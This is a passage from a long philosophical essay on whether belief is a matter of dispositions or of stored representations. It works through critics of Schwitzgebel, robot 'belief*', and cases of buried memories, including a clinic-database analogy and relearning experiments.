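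Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel describes several cases in the same way, as partial matches to a stereotype, when they need different explanations. They see the forgotten name as a problem of access. A man who feels sure of God in church and doubts him in the seminar room has conflicting beliefs. In Juliet and Ben, a conscious belief competes with a habit or with information that isn't available to consciousness. Moore and Botterill compare such cases to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they can't see an object but can still steer around it.

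A dispositionalist can recognise many of the same differences. Two people who can't recall a name differ in their dispositions if only one of them would recognise it in a list. Ben would turn the car round if someone mentioned the bridge, whereas someone who had never seen the email would ask what had happened to the bridge. The psychologist's tests for storage work by revealing such dispositions. The representationalist adds an explanation of why a prompt works, and Schwitzgebel has no reason to reject this explanation.

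They still disagree about what to call the result. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that Juliet literally has two contradictory beliefs. In *Superficialism about Belief* (2020), Schwitzgebel compares people in her position to someone who is outgoing in some ways but not others, whom we would not call both an extravert and an introvert. Moore and Botterill are closer to his view than their title suggests. They warn that having a representation does not settle what someone really believes, and they accept that there may be no definite answer about what she really believes. This position is hard to distinguish from Schwitzgebel's slogan that representation is not belief.

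### Whether a superficial account can explain anything

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that a disposition to act produces no action until some mental event occurs, such as the activation of a representation, just as a fragile glass does not break until something hits it. Dispositionalists could reply that the categorical basis of the disposition causes the action, but then they have to say what that basis is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think it can't be a kind of neural state, because nobody has found a kind that corresponds to each belief. If it is a representation, dispositionalists have adopted their opponents' explanation, and the dispute starts to look like one about words.

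In *Superficialism about Belief*, Schwitzgebel responds to the objection that representationalism explains behavior better. Suppose Alyssa says "Chicago" when asked for the capital of California. A representationalist explains that she retrieved a stored sentence, while a superficialist can say only that her answer fits the pattern of someone who believes that Chicago is the capital. Schwitzgebel grants that the representationalist's explanation would be better if it were true, but he compares current theories of belief to astronomy between Copernicus and Newton. Astronomers could predict where Mars would appear, but they explained its path by crystal spheres, magnetism or whirling vortices. Anyone who defined a planet as a body that a vortex carries around the sun would have needed a new definition later.

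This argument depends on our ignorance, which research might remove. Schwitzgebel accepted this in *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), where he said he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists found the structure people have when they believe that their daughter is at school.

His 2025 argument would still hold after that discovery. He compares Trina, who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, with Jordan, who has a quite different mental architecture but acts, feels and reasons about dungarees exactly as she does. Schwitzgebel argues that if we reserved the word "believe" for Trina, we would soon want another word for what she and Jordan share. That word would be more useful, because we usually care what our friends think in order to know how they will act and feel. So he now has less reason than in 2016 to change his mind when the science improves.

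### Sorting cards and justifying lies

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also rely on experiments. In work that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956, people sorted playing cards into piles. Some were told to collect the spades and clubs, and others to collect the non-diamonds and non-hearts. Both instructions pick out the same 26 cards, but people with the positive instruction were much faster and made fewer mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by the structure of people's beliefs about the task. Someone with the negative instruction has to recognise a spade as a spade and then work out that it is neither a diamond nor a heart. People also apply rules with "and" faster than rules with "or", so the effect isn't limited to rules with "not".

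A dispositionalist could say that believing one must collect non-diamonds and non-hearts simply includes a disposition to do it slowly. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reasonably ask where that disposition comes from. A better answer is that sorters keep the instruction in mind as a representation, which slows them down, but that this representation is not their belief. Suppose that after an hour a woman notices that she is picking out the black cards, and speeds up. She still believes that her task is to collect the non-diamonds and non-hearts, so the delay seems to have come from how she was applying the instruction, not from what she believed. A representationalist would reply that she has acquired a second belief, about black cards, and now uses it instead. The experiment is good evidence for structured representations, but it is compatible with both descriptions.

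Their main evidence comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had participants spend a long time turning knobs a quarter turn at a time, for no purpose. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to lie to the next participants by saying the task had been fun. Afterwards the $1 group rated the task higher than the $20 group did, the opposite of what we would expect if larger rewards produced more liking.

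Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, so those who received it could keep thinking the task was dull. The others had lied for almost nothing, which conflicted with their belief that they were good people. They relieved the resulting discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been enjoyable and that they had therefore not really lied. On this explanation, beliefs are inner states that obey laws, some of which would surprise most people.

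A dispositionalist can restate much of this. People who are disposed to think well of themselves feel uncomfortable after lying for little money and become disposed to speak well of the task. The discomfort is a conscious experience, so it counts as superficial in Schwitzgebel's sense. He can add that a rating reveals only one disposition, and that whether people fully believed the task was fun also depends partly on whether they would gladly do it again. But his account, unlike dissonance theory, gives no reason to expect people to speak better of the task rather than worse.

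The same research includes a test of whether people need to be aware of the conflict. In a design that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rank a set of items, such as household appliances, and then choose one of two that they ranked about equally. When they rank the items again, the chosen one tends to move up and the rejected one down. Matthew Lieberman and colleagues (2001) found the same shift in people whose amnesia prevented them from forming new conscious memories. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe the shift as considerably larger in amnesiacs, although Lieberman and colleagues reported only that it was as large as in other people. Either way, the amnesiacs were apparently justifying a choice they could not remember making.

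Part of such a shift could occur without any change of mind. Someone who ranks two albums sixth and seventh may slightly prefer the seventh. Her choice then reveals that preference, and her second ranking may reveal it again. If the rest of the shift is real, a dispositionalist can describe it as a change in what the amnesiacs are disposed to prefer, and can accept that some hidden trace of the choice caused it. He can't easily say that they believed they had made the choice, since they would have denied it or looked blank. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can say this, and can then apply one law to amnesiacs and everyone else, but they must accept that the amnesiacs had a belief they could not report or consciously think about.

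Other findings are less of a problem for dispositionalists. In the "sleeper effect", people reject a claim because it comes from an unreliable source but find it more convincing later, when they no longer connect it with the source. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find it unclear how a disposition could grow stronger if nothing ever triggers it. But a disposition can grow stronger without being triggered if the thing that has it changes, as when the rubber in an unused rubber band changes and the band becomes more brittle.

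Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) found similar evidence about inference. They showed people a rule such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then flashed a 3 too briefly for anyone to notice. This made people quicker to respond to an 8, but flashing an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. Schwitzgebel can accommodate the result because he counts readiness to draw conclusions among the cognitive dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can also explain it, by appealing to a mechanism that responds to the form of the rule.

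The experiments make it likely that structured representations cause much of our reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum then appeal to the principle that our best scientific explanations should determine what we take a thing to be. They admit that representationalists will often have to contradict everyday judgments about who believes what. Someone who thinks "belief" is a term for cognitive science to define can accept this, as people accepted that whales are not fish. Schwitzgebel thinks the word serves a different purpose, so he can accept every experimental result and still reject representationalism about belief.

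### Socrates and the hemlock

Moore and Botterill raise a different objection to the account, questioning whether beliefs have dispositional stereotypes at all. Socrates believed that his cup contained enough hemlock to kill him, and he drank it, because what people do about a belief depends on everything else they think and want. This was the standard objection to older forms of dispositionalism, and Schwitzgebel's qualification that other things must be equal is meant to answer it.

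Moore and Botterill argue that the qualification works only for the examples that dispositionalists choose. Most people who believe there is beer in the fridge like beer, or have friends who do, but a strict teetotaller might throw it out. People who believe that it is half past six in the morning may go back to sleep, run for a train or prepare for battle. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena hardly inclines most people to do anything except answer a quiz question. They say that defining a belief by its typical effects is like defining the distance between two towns by how long each form of transport takes, with limping as an exception. Schwitzgebel's example of a man who believes he is God's gift to women has a recognisable pattern, but they call that an attitude and not a belief.

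A dispositionalist can say more about the Napoleon example than critics allow. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena would be puzzled by a film in which he dies in Paris, and would conclude that he died on an island if they knew that St Helena is one. Most of these dispositions will never show, but the person still has them, just as a wine glass is fragile even while it sits in a padded box. Schwitzgebel also accepts that the list of dispositions that make up a belief is endless. If a woman believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, he counts a disposition she might have to wear them to repel an unwanted suitor as part of that belief.

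Nobody associates finding a garment hideous with choosing to wear it. We work out that this choice belongs on the list of dispositions from what she believes and what she wants. The content of the belief therefore unites the list, rather than any resemblance to a typical believer. Moore and Botterill seem right that "stereotype" is a misleading word for this, but their argument does not show that believing involves anything beyond the dispositions. Schwitzgebel never claimed to define belief without mentioning other mental states, so he could keep the dispositions and give up the claim that they form a stereotype.

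### Dispositions that stay inside

One could agree with Schwitzgebel that dispositions make a mental state what it is, but disagree about which ones. On this view, which we could call deep dispositionalism, an internal state would be the state it is because of its dispositions to affect other internal states, whether or not those dispositions ever show in what its owner does, feels or thinks.

Suppose engineers disconnect a lift's motor, doors and lights but leave its control box running. Pressing the button for the third floor still closes a switch in the box, and the closed switch would change how a second switch responded if someone then pressed five. No passenger could notice any of this, so on an account based only on what passengers can notice, the lift has no record of the call. A deep dispositionalist would say that it has one, because the first switch would affect the second.

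Schwitzgebel's cognitive dispositions also connect inner states with one another, but he requires the network to lead to behaviour and experience, and the deep dispositionalist does not. Unlike Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, she can describe the switch without giving it a content or a sentence-like structure. Her view of inner states is close to the functional account of vehicles. To turn it into an account of belief, she would have to say which inner dispositions make a state a belief rather than, say, a wish.

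Psychofunctionalists define each kind of attitude by the laws that cognitive science discovers about it, whereas other functionalists use common-sense truisms. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum combine psychofunctionalism with representationalism. On their view, to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a structured representation, and the laws about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine which relation it is. According to the laws they propose, people acquire beliefs automatically, feel discomfort when they meet contrary evidence, and change their beliefs in whatever way most easily relieves that discomfort.

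A psychofunctionalist counts only the dispositions that appear in general laws, while a deep dispositionalist could also count ones peculiar to a single person. This generality avoids the holism that troubled the functional account of symbols. The laws of dissonance apply to beliefs about bachelors and beliefs about tigers alike, so Jones and Smith can both have beliefs about bachelors however much they disagree about bachelors. But because the laws are so general, we can't use them to identify which belief someone has. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum need the content and structure of the representation for that, so they still need an account of when two representations are the same.

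Defining belief by the laws of human psychology may also exclude too much. A creature might calmly correct itself whenever it met contrary evidence. If belief requires the discomfort of cognitive dissonance, this creature has no beliefs, even though it handles evidence better than we do. A psychofunctionalist could drop the law about dissonance from the definition, but would then need a reason for keeping the others. Schwitzgebel makes the related objection that an account of belief in general should not depend on details of how humans happen to work.

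### Robots and the asterisk

The complaint matters to Schwitzgebel partly because of artificial intelligence. His own account of belief includes conscious experience, so he can't say whether a robot believes anything without knowing whether it is conscious. He expects experts to disagree about that for a long time, so he introduces the term "belief*" for a state that requires only behavioural dispositions and the cognitive dispositions that we can define in terms of them.

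Schwitzgebel's example is a robot that assists nurses. If it rolls straight to the second drawer when a patient needs pills, tells people that the pills are there and starts a search when it finds the drawer empty, then it believes* that they are in the drawer. A language model could have beliefs* too if its answers were stable and it drew the obvious conclusions from them. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese. It answered iron, then gave a list and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He decided that models of that time did not have beliefs* on such matters, though they came closer on common knowledge such as the capital of France, and he noted that the situation was changing fast. He expects people to tire of the asterisk and drop it, so that the ordinary word "believe" comes to cover robots whether or not they are conscious.

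## Representations buried too deeply to be used

A robot that had recorded where the pills were, but could never act on the record, would not believe* that they were in the drawer. Schwitzgebel's test concerns only what the robot is ready to do, so it leaves open whether the record still represents anything. The same question arises about people. Suppose Vera learned at five that her neighbour's dog was called Bramble. Seventy years later, the structure she formed is still in her brain, almost unchanged. But no question, photograph, smell or visit to her old street would bring the name to mind, and the structure would not affect anything else she did.

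Vera's case gives us an argument against dispositional accounts:

1. Vera has stored a representation of the dog's name.
2. No ordinary circumstance would lead her to use it.
3. If having a representation is being disposed to use it, then Vera does not have this one.
4. But she does have it.

If all four claims are true, having a representation can't be the same as being disposed to use it. But someone could accept the first claim and reject the last. Similarly, if builders sealed a letter inside a wall, the letter is in the house, but we might hesitate to say that the present owners have it.

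The argument has no well-known author. Kaye describes a similar case, though he uses it to defend a dispositional account of belief. He imagines that he once accepted Christianity and stored the sentence "Jesus changed water into wine". He later gave up the religion, but checking everything a mind has stored after every change of opinion would take too much work, so the sentence is still there. He has not come across it for years, and would erase it if he did. Kaye concludes that he no longer believes the sentence, because he is disposed to behave and think exactly like someone who never stored it. Vera's case differs because she has never rejected what she stored and just can't reach it.

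### What the argument threatens

Representations that can't be used pose the least difficulty for dispositional accounts of belief. A dispositionalist can accept that Vera has a representation of the dog's name and deny that she believes the dog's name was Bramble. We already need to distinguish storing something from believing it, since people store many things that they don't believe. Kaye, for example, remembers the first verse of the Bible but doesn't believe it.

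He also argues that someone can believe something without having stored it. He imagines that Romulus has stored a sentence P, while Remus has stored Q and "if Q then P" and infers P exactly when Romulus retrieves it. They act alike and would credit themselves with the same beliefs, so it would be odd to say that only Romulus believes P. If Kaye is right about both cases, storing a sentence is neither necessary nor sufficient for believing it, and Vera's buried structure is no evidence that she believes anything.

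If Wimmer is right that people can believe something without being disposed to reason from it, we can't conclude that Vera lacks the belief merely because she would never reason from it. But she also lacks every other disposition we associate with the belief. She would not say the name, recognise it or feel surprised to hear a different one.

The argument is a more serious problem for an account of what it is to have a representation at all. On such an account, we can't say that Vera has the representation but not the belief, because having the representation is supposed to consist in the disposition she lacks.

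It is also a problem for the functional account of when two vehicles are the same. Suppose Vera has a second buried structure, formed when she learned her first telephone number. If neither structure would do anything in ordinary circumstances, they have the same functional role, namely none. They also pass the swap test, because exchanging them would make no difference to any later step. So the functional account would count the structure for a dog's name and the structure for a telephone number as the same type of vehicle. A functionalist can avoid this by including what the structures would do if reactivated, but must then say which ways of reactivating them count.

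The rival account, which sorts vehicles by the properties that mental processes detect, applies more easily to this case. A pound coin at the bottom of a lake still has the diameter that a vending machine would detect. Likewise, Vera's two structures may still differ in whatever property her memory processes once detected, even though no process now reaches them. And if causal descent makes a structure the same individual over time, the structure in Vera's head is the one she formed at five. But neither point shows that it still represents the dog's name, just as identifying the coin doesn't settle whether it is still money.

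### Blocked dispositions and lost ones

Vera may be disposed to use her representation even though she never would, because dispositions don't always manifest when expected. The simplest theory of dispositions rules this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* calls this theory the Simple Conditional Analysis. It holds that a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. On this analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone dropped it. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed the analysis, but most philosophers now think that counterexamples refute it.

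One kind of counterexample involves a mask, which prevents a disposition from showing without removing it. If someone packs a glass in foam and drops the box, the glass doesn't break, but it is still fragile. Exam nerves can mask knowledge in the same way. A student goes blank when she reads the question, then remembers the answer after she leaves the room.

Another kind involves a fink, which removes a disposition just when its trigger occurs. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power whenever something is about to touch the wire. The wire is live until then, but it would not give anyone a shock. Vera's disposition to recall the dog's name would be finkish if she had it until somebody asked about the dog, but the question caused her brain to destroy the only path to the name before she could answer.

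Adding "if other things are equal" helps the simple analysis only if we can say what has to be equal. Otherwise, it tells us only that the glass would break unless something stopped it, and it is just as trivial that Vera would recall the name unless something stopped her. *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions*, which defends a dispositional account of meaning, proposes two more definite triggering conditions, and no others, for a disposition to make an inference: the person considers the inference, and she has no motivating reason against making it. It treats failures due to neural malfunction separately. But these conditions don't help with Vera, who can't consider an inference from the dog's name because she can't bring the name to mind.

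Whether burial is a mask or a loss depends partly on what is wrong. Other activity in Vera's brain might be suppressing an intact path to the name. This is like the foam around the glass, except that the obstacle is inside the person who is supposed to have the disposition. Or the path might have disappeared decades ago, in which case nothing is holding back a response.

David Lewis's more complicated 1997 analysis helps to separate the two. Roughly, he held that a thing has a disposition if it has some internal property that, if kept for long enough, would combine with the trigger to cause the response. This deals with the fink, because the live wire has the right property until the device interferes. But if Vera's path to the name has gone, she has no such property to keep, because the stored structure is only part of what she would need to answer.

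The structure itself may still be disposed to produce a certain pattern of activity if the right signal arrives, just as it was when Vera was five. No such signal arrives, so this disposition never shows. The structure may therefore have kept its disposition to be read even though Vera has lost her disposition to read it. An account of what *Vera* represents can't simply treat the structure's disposition as evidence of hers.

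If a surgeon restored the path, Vera would recall the name. This makes her disposed to acquire the disposition to recall it, but she doesn't have that disposition yet. Martin also described a dead wire with a device that makes it live whenever something is about to touch it. The wire would give a shock if touched, but it isn't live yet. Kaye discusses a similar case from the philosopher Robert Audi, in which a man is telling an exciting story at dinner. He would agree at once that he was talking too loudly if the thought occurred to him, but it hasn't, so he doesn't yet believe it.

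Kaye's own definition of belief shows how easy it is to blur this distinction. He says that someone believes a thing if she is disposed to use a representation of it in reasoning and planning *when such a representation is explicitly formulated*, that is, active and available to the relevant processes. This condition leaves out how hard the representation is to retrieve. If an old neighbour told Vera that the dog's name was Bramble, she would have an active representation of that fact and would probably use it. If he told her it was Biscuit, she would probably use that instead. Kaye recognises that he needs to distinguish believing something from being disposed to come to believe it, since otherwise Vera would already believe everything that a trustworthy neighbour might tell her.

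### A record whose pointer has gone

Vera still seems different from someone who never learned the dog's name. A surgeon could restore Vera's memory without knowing the name, but would have to tell the other person the name. We can examine this difference more precisely in a computer.

A clinic's computer stores each patient's record in a numbered block on a disk and keeps an index of pointers, which give the block number for each patient. Patient 318's record is in block 7,204 and contains a two-digit code for the patient's allergy: 00 for none, 01 for aspirin, 10 for penicillin and 11 for latex. Patient 318's code is 10. A technician accidentally deletes the pointer to this record but leaves the block untouched. When the receptionist types 318, the computer displays "No such patient."

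The staff could get the right answer back in several ways, from the mildest intervention to the most drastic:

| What the staff do | What they have to supply |
|---|---|
| Search by surname, if a separate index of surnames has survived | A better cue |
| Make the computer read every block in turn | A command that they never normally use |
| Restore the pointer | The number 7,204 |
| Install a program that can read the record, if the old program has gone as well | The rules of the code |
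| Ask the patient and type in a new record | The allergy itself |

If a search by surname works, the record was never buried, and the receptionist only needed to search differently. Reading every block takes longer, but it uses only what the computer already has. Whether the record counts as buried in that case depends on whether we consider a full search an ordinary circumstance. Restoring the pointer changes the computer but not the record. In the last row, the staff could get the same result if the old record had never existed.

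The computer doesn't have a representation just because *some* intervention would lead it to use one. Take any claim the computer can express, such as that patient 900 is allergic to latex. Typing in the claim would lead the computer to use a representation of it, so by this standard the computer already has one. A new computer with an empty disk would have a record of every patient's allergies, including records that contradict each other. If the staff may also rebuild the machine, it would already represent claims it can't yet express, and so would any other machine they could rebuild in the same way.

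The intervention must not supply the information it recovers. We can test for this by keeping the intervention the same and imagining a different record. If block 7,204 had contained 01, restoring the pointer would have led the computer to report aspirin, so the answer depends on the record. But if the staff had typed in "penicillin", the computer would have reported penicillin whatever the old record contained, because the information would have come from the staff.

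The limit can't be on how much information someone supplies. If the disk has 65,536 (2¹⁶) blocks, the technician must supply sixteen binary digits to specify the block from which she recovers two. This is harmless because she would have supplied the same sixteen digits if the patient had been allergic to something else.

The limit also cannot exclude every cue that mentions the answer. Suppose someone asks Vera whether the dog's name was Bramble, and she says yes. The question contained the name, but she may still have drawn on her memory. Her answer depends on something she stored if she would have said no to "Biscuit", but not if she would have said yes to any name.

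Besides keeping the intervention the same, we need to require that the choice of intervention not depend on the answer. Suppose the disk also holds the options for a drop-down menu, with "none" in block 1, "aspirin" in block 2, "penicillin" in block 3 and "latex" in block 4. A technician who has just telephoned the patient makes a new pointer from 318 to block 3, and the computer reports penicillin. If block 3 had contained "latex", the computer would have reported latex, so the answer does depend on what was already on the disk. But the technician had to know the allergy to choose the right block.

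The same addition deals with a trick that would otherwise let any structure represent anything. A program that reads the allergy code might leave both digits alone, reverse the first, reverse the second or reverse both. Exactly one of these four programs will turn any given pair of digits into 10. Someone who wanted the computer to report penicillin could therefore pick any two digits and install the program that gave that result, but she would be supplying the information herself by choosing the program. If the clinic had always reversed both digits for security, a technician could reinstall the program that reverses them back without knowing anything about the patient.

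This also shows that the digits 10 mean penicillin only because of how the clinic's programs write and read them. If the clinic had chosen one of the four programs at random for each patient and then lost its list of choices, the digits would fit every allergy equally well, and no one could tell from the block alone what patient 318 was allergic to.

Even with the addition, the limit admits too many cases. Kaye points out that he doesn't believe that 78 × 67 = 5,226 until he does the multiplication. Giving him a pencil and a quiet minute would not supply the answer, but he would soon have a representation of it. Before that, he had only the ability to work it out. In the clinic, altering block 7,204 would change only what the computer could recover about patient 318. But we probably could not change Kaye's answer to 78 × 67 by altering something in his head without also changing his answers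 to many other calculations. This suggests that we should look for a particular structure on which the recovered answer depends, as well as the absence of outside help.

The limit therefore explains how Vera differs from someone who never knew the dog's name, since Vera still has the information. But it doesn't follow that she is disposed to use it. A dispositionalist who counted every intervention within the limit would have to say that people are disposed to do whatever they would do after brain surgery, as long as the surgeon didn't tell them anything. It is more accurate to say how drastic an intervention would have to be, at minimum, to recover the information. A name that comes back with a photograph is readily accessible, but one that only surgery could recover is not, even though the surgeon wouldn't need to know it.

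### Whether an unused structure represents anything

The argument about Vera began with the claim that she has stored a representation. Some philosophers would reject this claim because they think a structure represents something only if some system uses it or has the function of using it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories hold that a representation's content depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that produce or use it. These functions are biological, as secreting melatonin is for the pineal gland, and philosophers usually explain them by what natural selection or a similar process favoured.

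Ruth Millikan, the best-known defender of such a theory, emphasises the systems that use a representation, which she calls its consumers. Very roughly, a bee's dance represents nectar in a certain place because the bees that watch it can do their job in the normal way only if nectar is there. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) requires that a system be able to use a structure's relation to the world, such as a correlation or a map-like correspondence, to carry out its tasks. Rosa Cao has argued that a signal in the brain carries meaning only for a receiver that can benefit from it and respond to it flexibly.

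A good argument for these views is that we posit representations to explain how creatures cope with their surroundings, and a structure that does nothing can't help explain that. The clinic's reversed digits suggest something similar, since nothing would make 10 mean penicillin rather than latex without the programs that write and read the code. If no process in Vera had ever been able to read her structure, it is hard to see why it would be about a dog's name.

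But some process in Vera could once read it, and theories that rely on history can take this into account. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because natural selection favoured hearts for doing that. Similarly, Vera's memory system may have the function of keeping structures for later use, and it produced this one in the normal way. A teleological theorist could say that the structure still represents the dog's name, although nothing can now use it. The first claim of the argument is therefore compatible with a broadly teleological theory. It conflicts mainly with theories that require a current receiver, or at least a relation that some system can still exploit.

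In *Representation and unexploited content*, Cummins and colleagues (2006) argue that teleological theories have a deeper problem. They claim that cognitive science needs to allow for unexploited content, which is content that a representation has but that the system containing it cannot currently use, and that teleological theories cannot allow for it. They think philosophers have overlooked such content partly by confusing representing something with indicating it, as smoke indicates fire, and partly by tending to think of representation as a kind of reference, as though every representation worked like a name.

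A map example makes it plausible that a representation can contain information its owner can't yet use. A walker who doesn't know what contour lines are for uses her map only to follow paths. A friend then teaches her to read contours, using a map of a different region. Afterwards she can use her own map to avoid a steep climb. The friend told her nothing about the hills on her map, so the map must already have contained that information. If the map came to represent the hills only when she learned to read contours, we couldn't explain why the lesson worked so well.

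A teleological theorist can reply that the contours already had a function, because the mapmaker drew them for people who could read them. Nobody draws maps in brains for other readers, so the relevant case is a brain structure that happens to match some feature of the world and that no process has used until the animal learns to use it. The match explains why the animal can learn so easily. We could say that the animal discovered content that was already there, or that the structure carried usable information and became a representation of the feature only when the animal used it. The second description explains the learning just as well, so this kind of example doesn't settle whether unused content is really content.

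Even if it is, Vera's case differs from the walker's because the walker uses the map, though not everything on it, while Vera doesn't use her structure at all. Yet she is in one way a better example for opponents of use-based theories, since she could once exploit the structure that she now can't.

The claim that Vera has stored a representation may appeal to us partly because we picture a small, legible label in her head with "Bramble" written on it. David Kirsh criticised this sort of picture in 1990. He argued that whether information is explicit depends on how quickly a system can get at it and use it, not on whether it is written down in plain view. In a printed telephone directory, a person's number is explicit because we can look up the name in seconds. The directory also shows whose number 555 0142 is, in the same clear print, but a reader might need days to find it.

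By this standard, the clinic's record stopped being explicit when the technician deleted the pointer, although its digits did not change. If the computer needs a thousandth of a second to read each block, searching all 65,536 will take up to 66 seconds. It used to need only two steps, one to look up the pointer and one to read the record. The computer can still find the record, so the record has become less explicit but has not disappeared. Vera has no equivalent of the full search, so for her the name is not explicit to any degree. We can't tell from Kirsh's view whether her structure represents anything, because information can be implicit and still be information. But it does follow from his view that the name may be unavailable to Vera even if a scientist with the right instruments could read it.

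### Verdicts on Vera

A superficial dispositionalist will say that Vera doesn't believe the dog's name was Bramble. He can allow that she has a representation of it, just as he could allow that Andi has a representation of the height of newborn giraffes.

A representationalist who separates storing a belief from having access to it may, but need not, say that Vera has the belief without being able to access it. Moore and Botterill note that the circumstances in which a representation operates as a belief might arise every day or only once in a lifetime, and they see no need for a general rule about where believing begins. There is even less reason to insist that Vera believes anything when the structure in question would never take effect.

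In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich argues that psychology should distinguish beliefs from other inner states that help to cause them. When someone judges how far away a chair is, for example, her visual system may rely on the small difference between the images in her two eyes, but she has no belief about that difference. Stich identifies beliefs by two features. They are accessible to consciousness, and they are inferentially integrated, that is, able to combine with a person's other beliefs in reasoning. Vera's structure has neither feature, so even if it turned out to influence her in some hidden way, Stich's distinction would count against calling it a belief.

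A deep dispositionalist counts effects that never reach the surface, so she will look for hidden influences. Vera's structure might make it slightly harder for her brain to store similar names, or easier to store "Bramble" a second time. If so, the structure still has an effect in her, or is disposed to have one.

An internal effect is relevant only if it depends on what the record contains. Patient 318's record takes up block 7,204, so the computer has to write new records elsewhere, but meaningless digits would have the same effect. A program that adds up all the digits on the disk each night to detect damage is a better example. Patient 318's code is 10, so the record adds 1 to the total. If the code were 11, it would add 2. The record's particular digits therefore affect another internal state, even though no member of staff can retrieve the record.

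This is enough to make the record a different internal state from one that contains 11, but not enough to make it a record of a penicillin allergy. The code for aspirin, 01, would also add 1, so the nightly total would be the same for either drug. Even if the total were different for every code, it would still be a check on digits and not on allergies. A deep dispositionalist who wants to know what a buried structure represents, and not just whether it is still an active part of the system, needs effects that are somehow related to its content. If Vera's structure made "Bramble" easier to relearn but had no effect on other names, that would be a good candidate.

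The hardest case for this view is a structure with no internal effects at all. Suppose the clinic stops running its nightly check, and nothing else on the computer would ever respond to block 7,204. A deep dispositionalist might appeal to the idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Martin and John Heil, that every intrinsic property is both dispositional and categorical. If so, a structure can't lose its dispositions while keeping all its intrinsic properties, and the block is still ready to affect a suitable reader. But it would be just as ready if someone took the disk out and put it in a drawer. Similarly, Vera's structure might still be ready to affect suitable cells if a surgeon could remove it intact and keep it in a jar. This readiness belongs to the structure and doesn't show that Vera still represents anything with it.

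She could instead count what the structure would do if someone reconnected it without supplying the information. She could then still say that Vera has the representation, but only by treating a disposition Vera could acquire as one Vera already has.

It would be more consistent to say that a structure with no internal effects, and no disposition to have any in the system as it stands, is not one of that system's representations, even if it used to be. Uncomfortably, this means a representation could cease to exist because of damage elsewhere in the brain, and come back when a surgeon repaired the damage, although the structure itself had not changed. But some ordinary dispositions seem to behave this way. A key loses its power to open the front door when a locksmith changes the lock, and regains it if he puts the old lock back.

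## Experiments on memories that ordinary cues do not reach

Vera is imaginary, and a real person like her would be hard to find. If nothing she said or did depended on her memory of the dog, nobody would have any reason to think she still had it. A better cue may bring back something a person has failed to recall, so the failure doesn't show that the memory is buried. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, asked people to learn lists of up to 48 words from named categories and tested them straight away. People recalled more words when they saw the category names again, especially if the list was long and the categories were small. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the extra words had been available but not accessible without the category names.

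A category name is an ordinary cue, so those words differ from Vera's memory, which ordinary cues do not reach. To study memories like hers, psychologists measure how fast people relearn what they have forgotten, and neuroscientists reactivate the brain cells that were active when an animal learned something.

### Relearning forgotten pairs

Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published the first experiments on memory in 1885, learned lists of nonsense syllables and later relearned them. If a list took him 20 attempts the first time and 12 the second, he had saved eight attempts, or 40 per cent. Psychologists call this advantage savings. MacLeod, in *The Six R's of Remembering*, calls this method the first implicit measure of memory, because it can detect a memory in someone who doesn't know he has seen the list before.

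Someone might also learn a list faster because of practice or because the syllables are familiar. In the 1970s the psychologist Thomas Nelson controlled for this by comparing forgotten pairs with new pairs made from the same parts. Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, used his design with 35 students. Each student learned 20 pairs of a number and a noun, such as 17 and "doctor", until she had picked the right noun from five options once for each number without merely guessing. Two to four weeks later, the students saw the numbers and recalled fewer than 20 per cent of the nouns. They then tried to match the 20 numbers with the 20 nouns on a sheet, but got only about one in seven of the unrecalled pairs right.

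The experimenters took the pairs that a student had neither recalled nor matched, left about half of them unchanged and shuffled the rest. For example, a student might study 17 with "doctor" again, but 96 with "book", which had originally gone with 44. After seeing each pair for five seconds, the students gave the right noun for 38.3 per cent of the 248 unchanged pairs and 25.3 per cent of the 249 shuffled ones. They also did better on the unchanged pairs in a second matching test, by 46.0 per cent to 33.7 per cent. When they had unlimited time to recall the noun, the difference was smaller, 38.3 per cent to 31.3 per cent, and only just statistically significant.

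Showing a student the pair again gives her the answer, but the five seconds gave her just as much information about a new pair as about an old one. The difference must therefore come from something that the original learning left behind. Perhaps the old pairings made the shuffled ones harder to learn, and the old pairs were not themselves easier to relearn, but the old pairings could have interfered only if they had left a trace.

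It is less certain that the students had lost the ability to recognise the pairs. They had to match 20 nouns to 20 numbers, which is harder than the test they had passed at the start, choosing one noun from five. The experimenters used the harder test because an easier one might have helped the students relearn the old pairs. So the savings came from memories that two demanding tests had failed to detect, but an easier test might have detected some of them.

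Savings in relearning may last almost as long as Vera's memory would need to last. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* describes a man who relearned a list of adjectives, such as "angry", "precise" and "timid", 67 years after using them in his dissertation. The original word order seemed to help him, though he was not aware of anything special about the words. The researchers call this result "suggestive", and it comes from one person.

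A deep dispositionalist can treat savings as the kind of hidden effect she was looking for, because they depend on which pair the person originally learned. A superficial dispositionalist can accept them too, since faster learning shows in behaviour. But he would hardly say that a student believes 17 goes with "doctor" just because the student would learn that pair a little faster than another pair.

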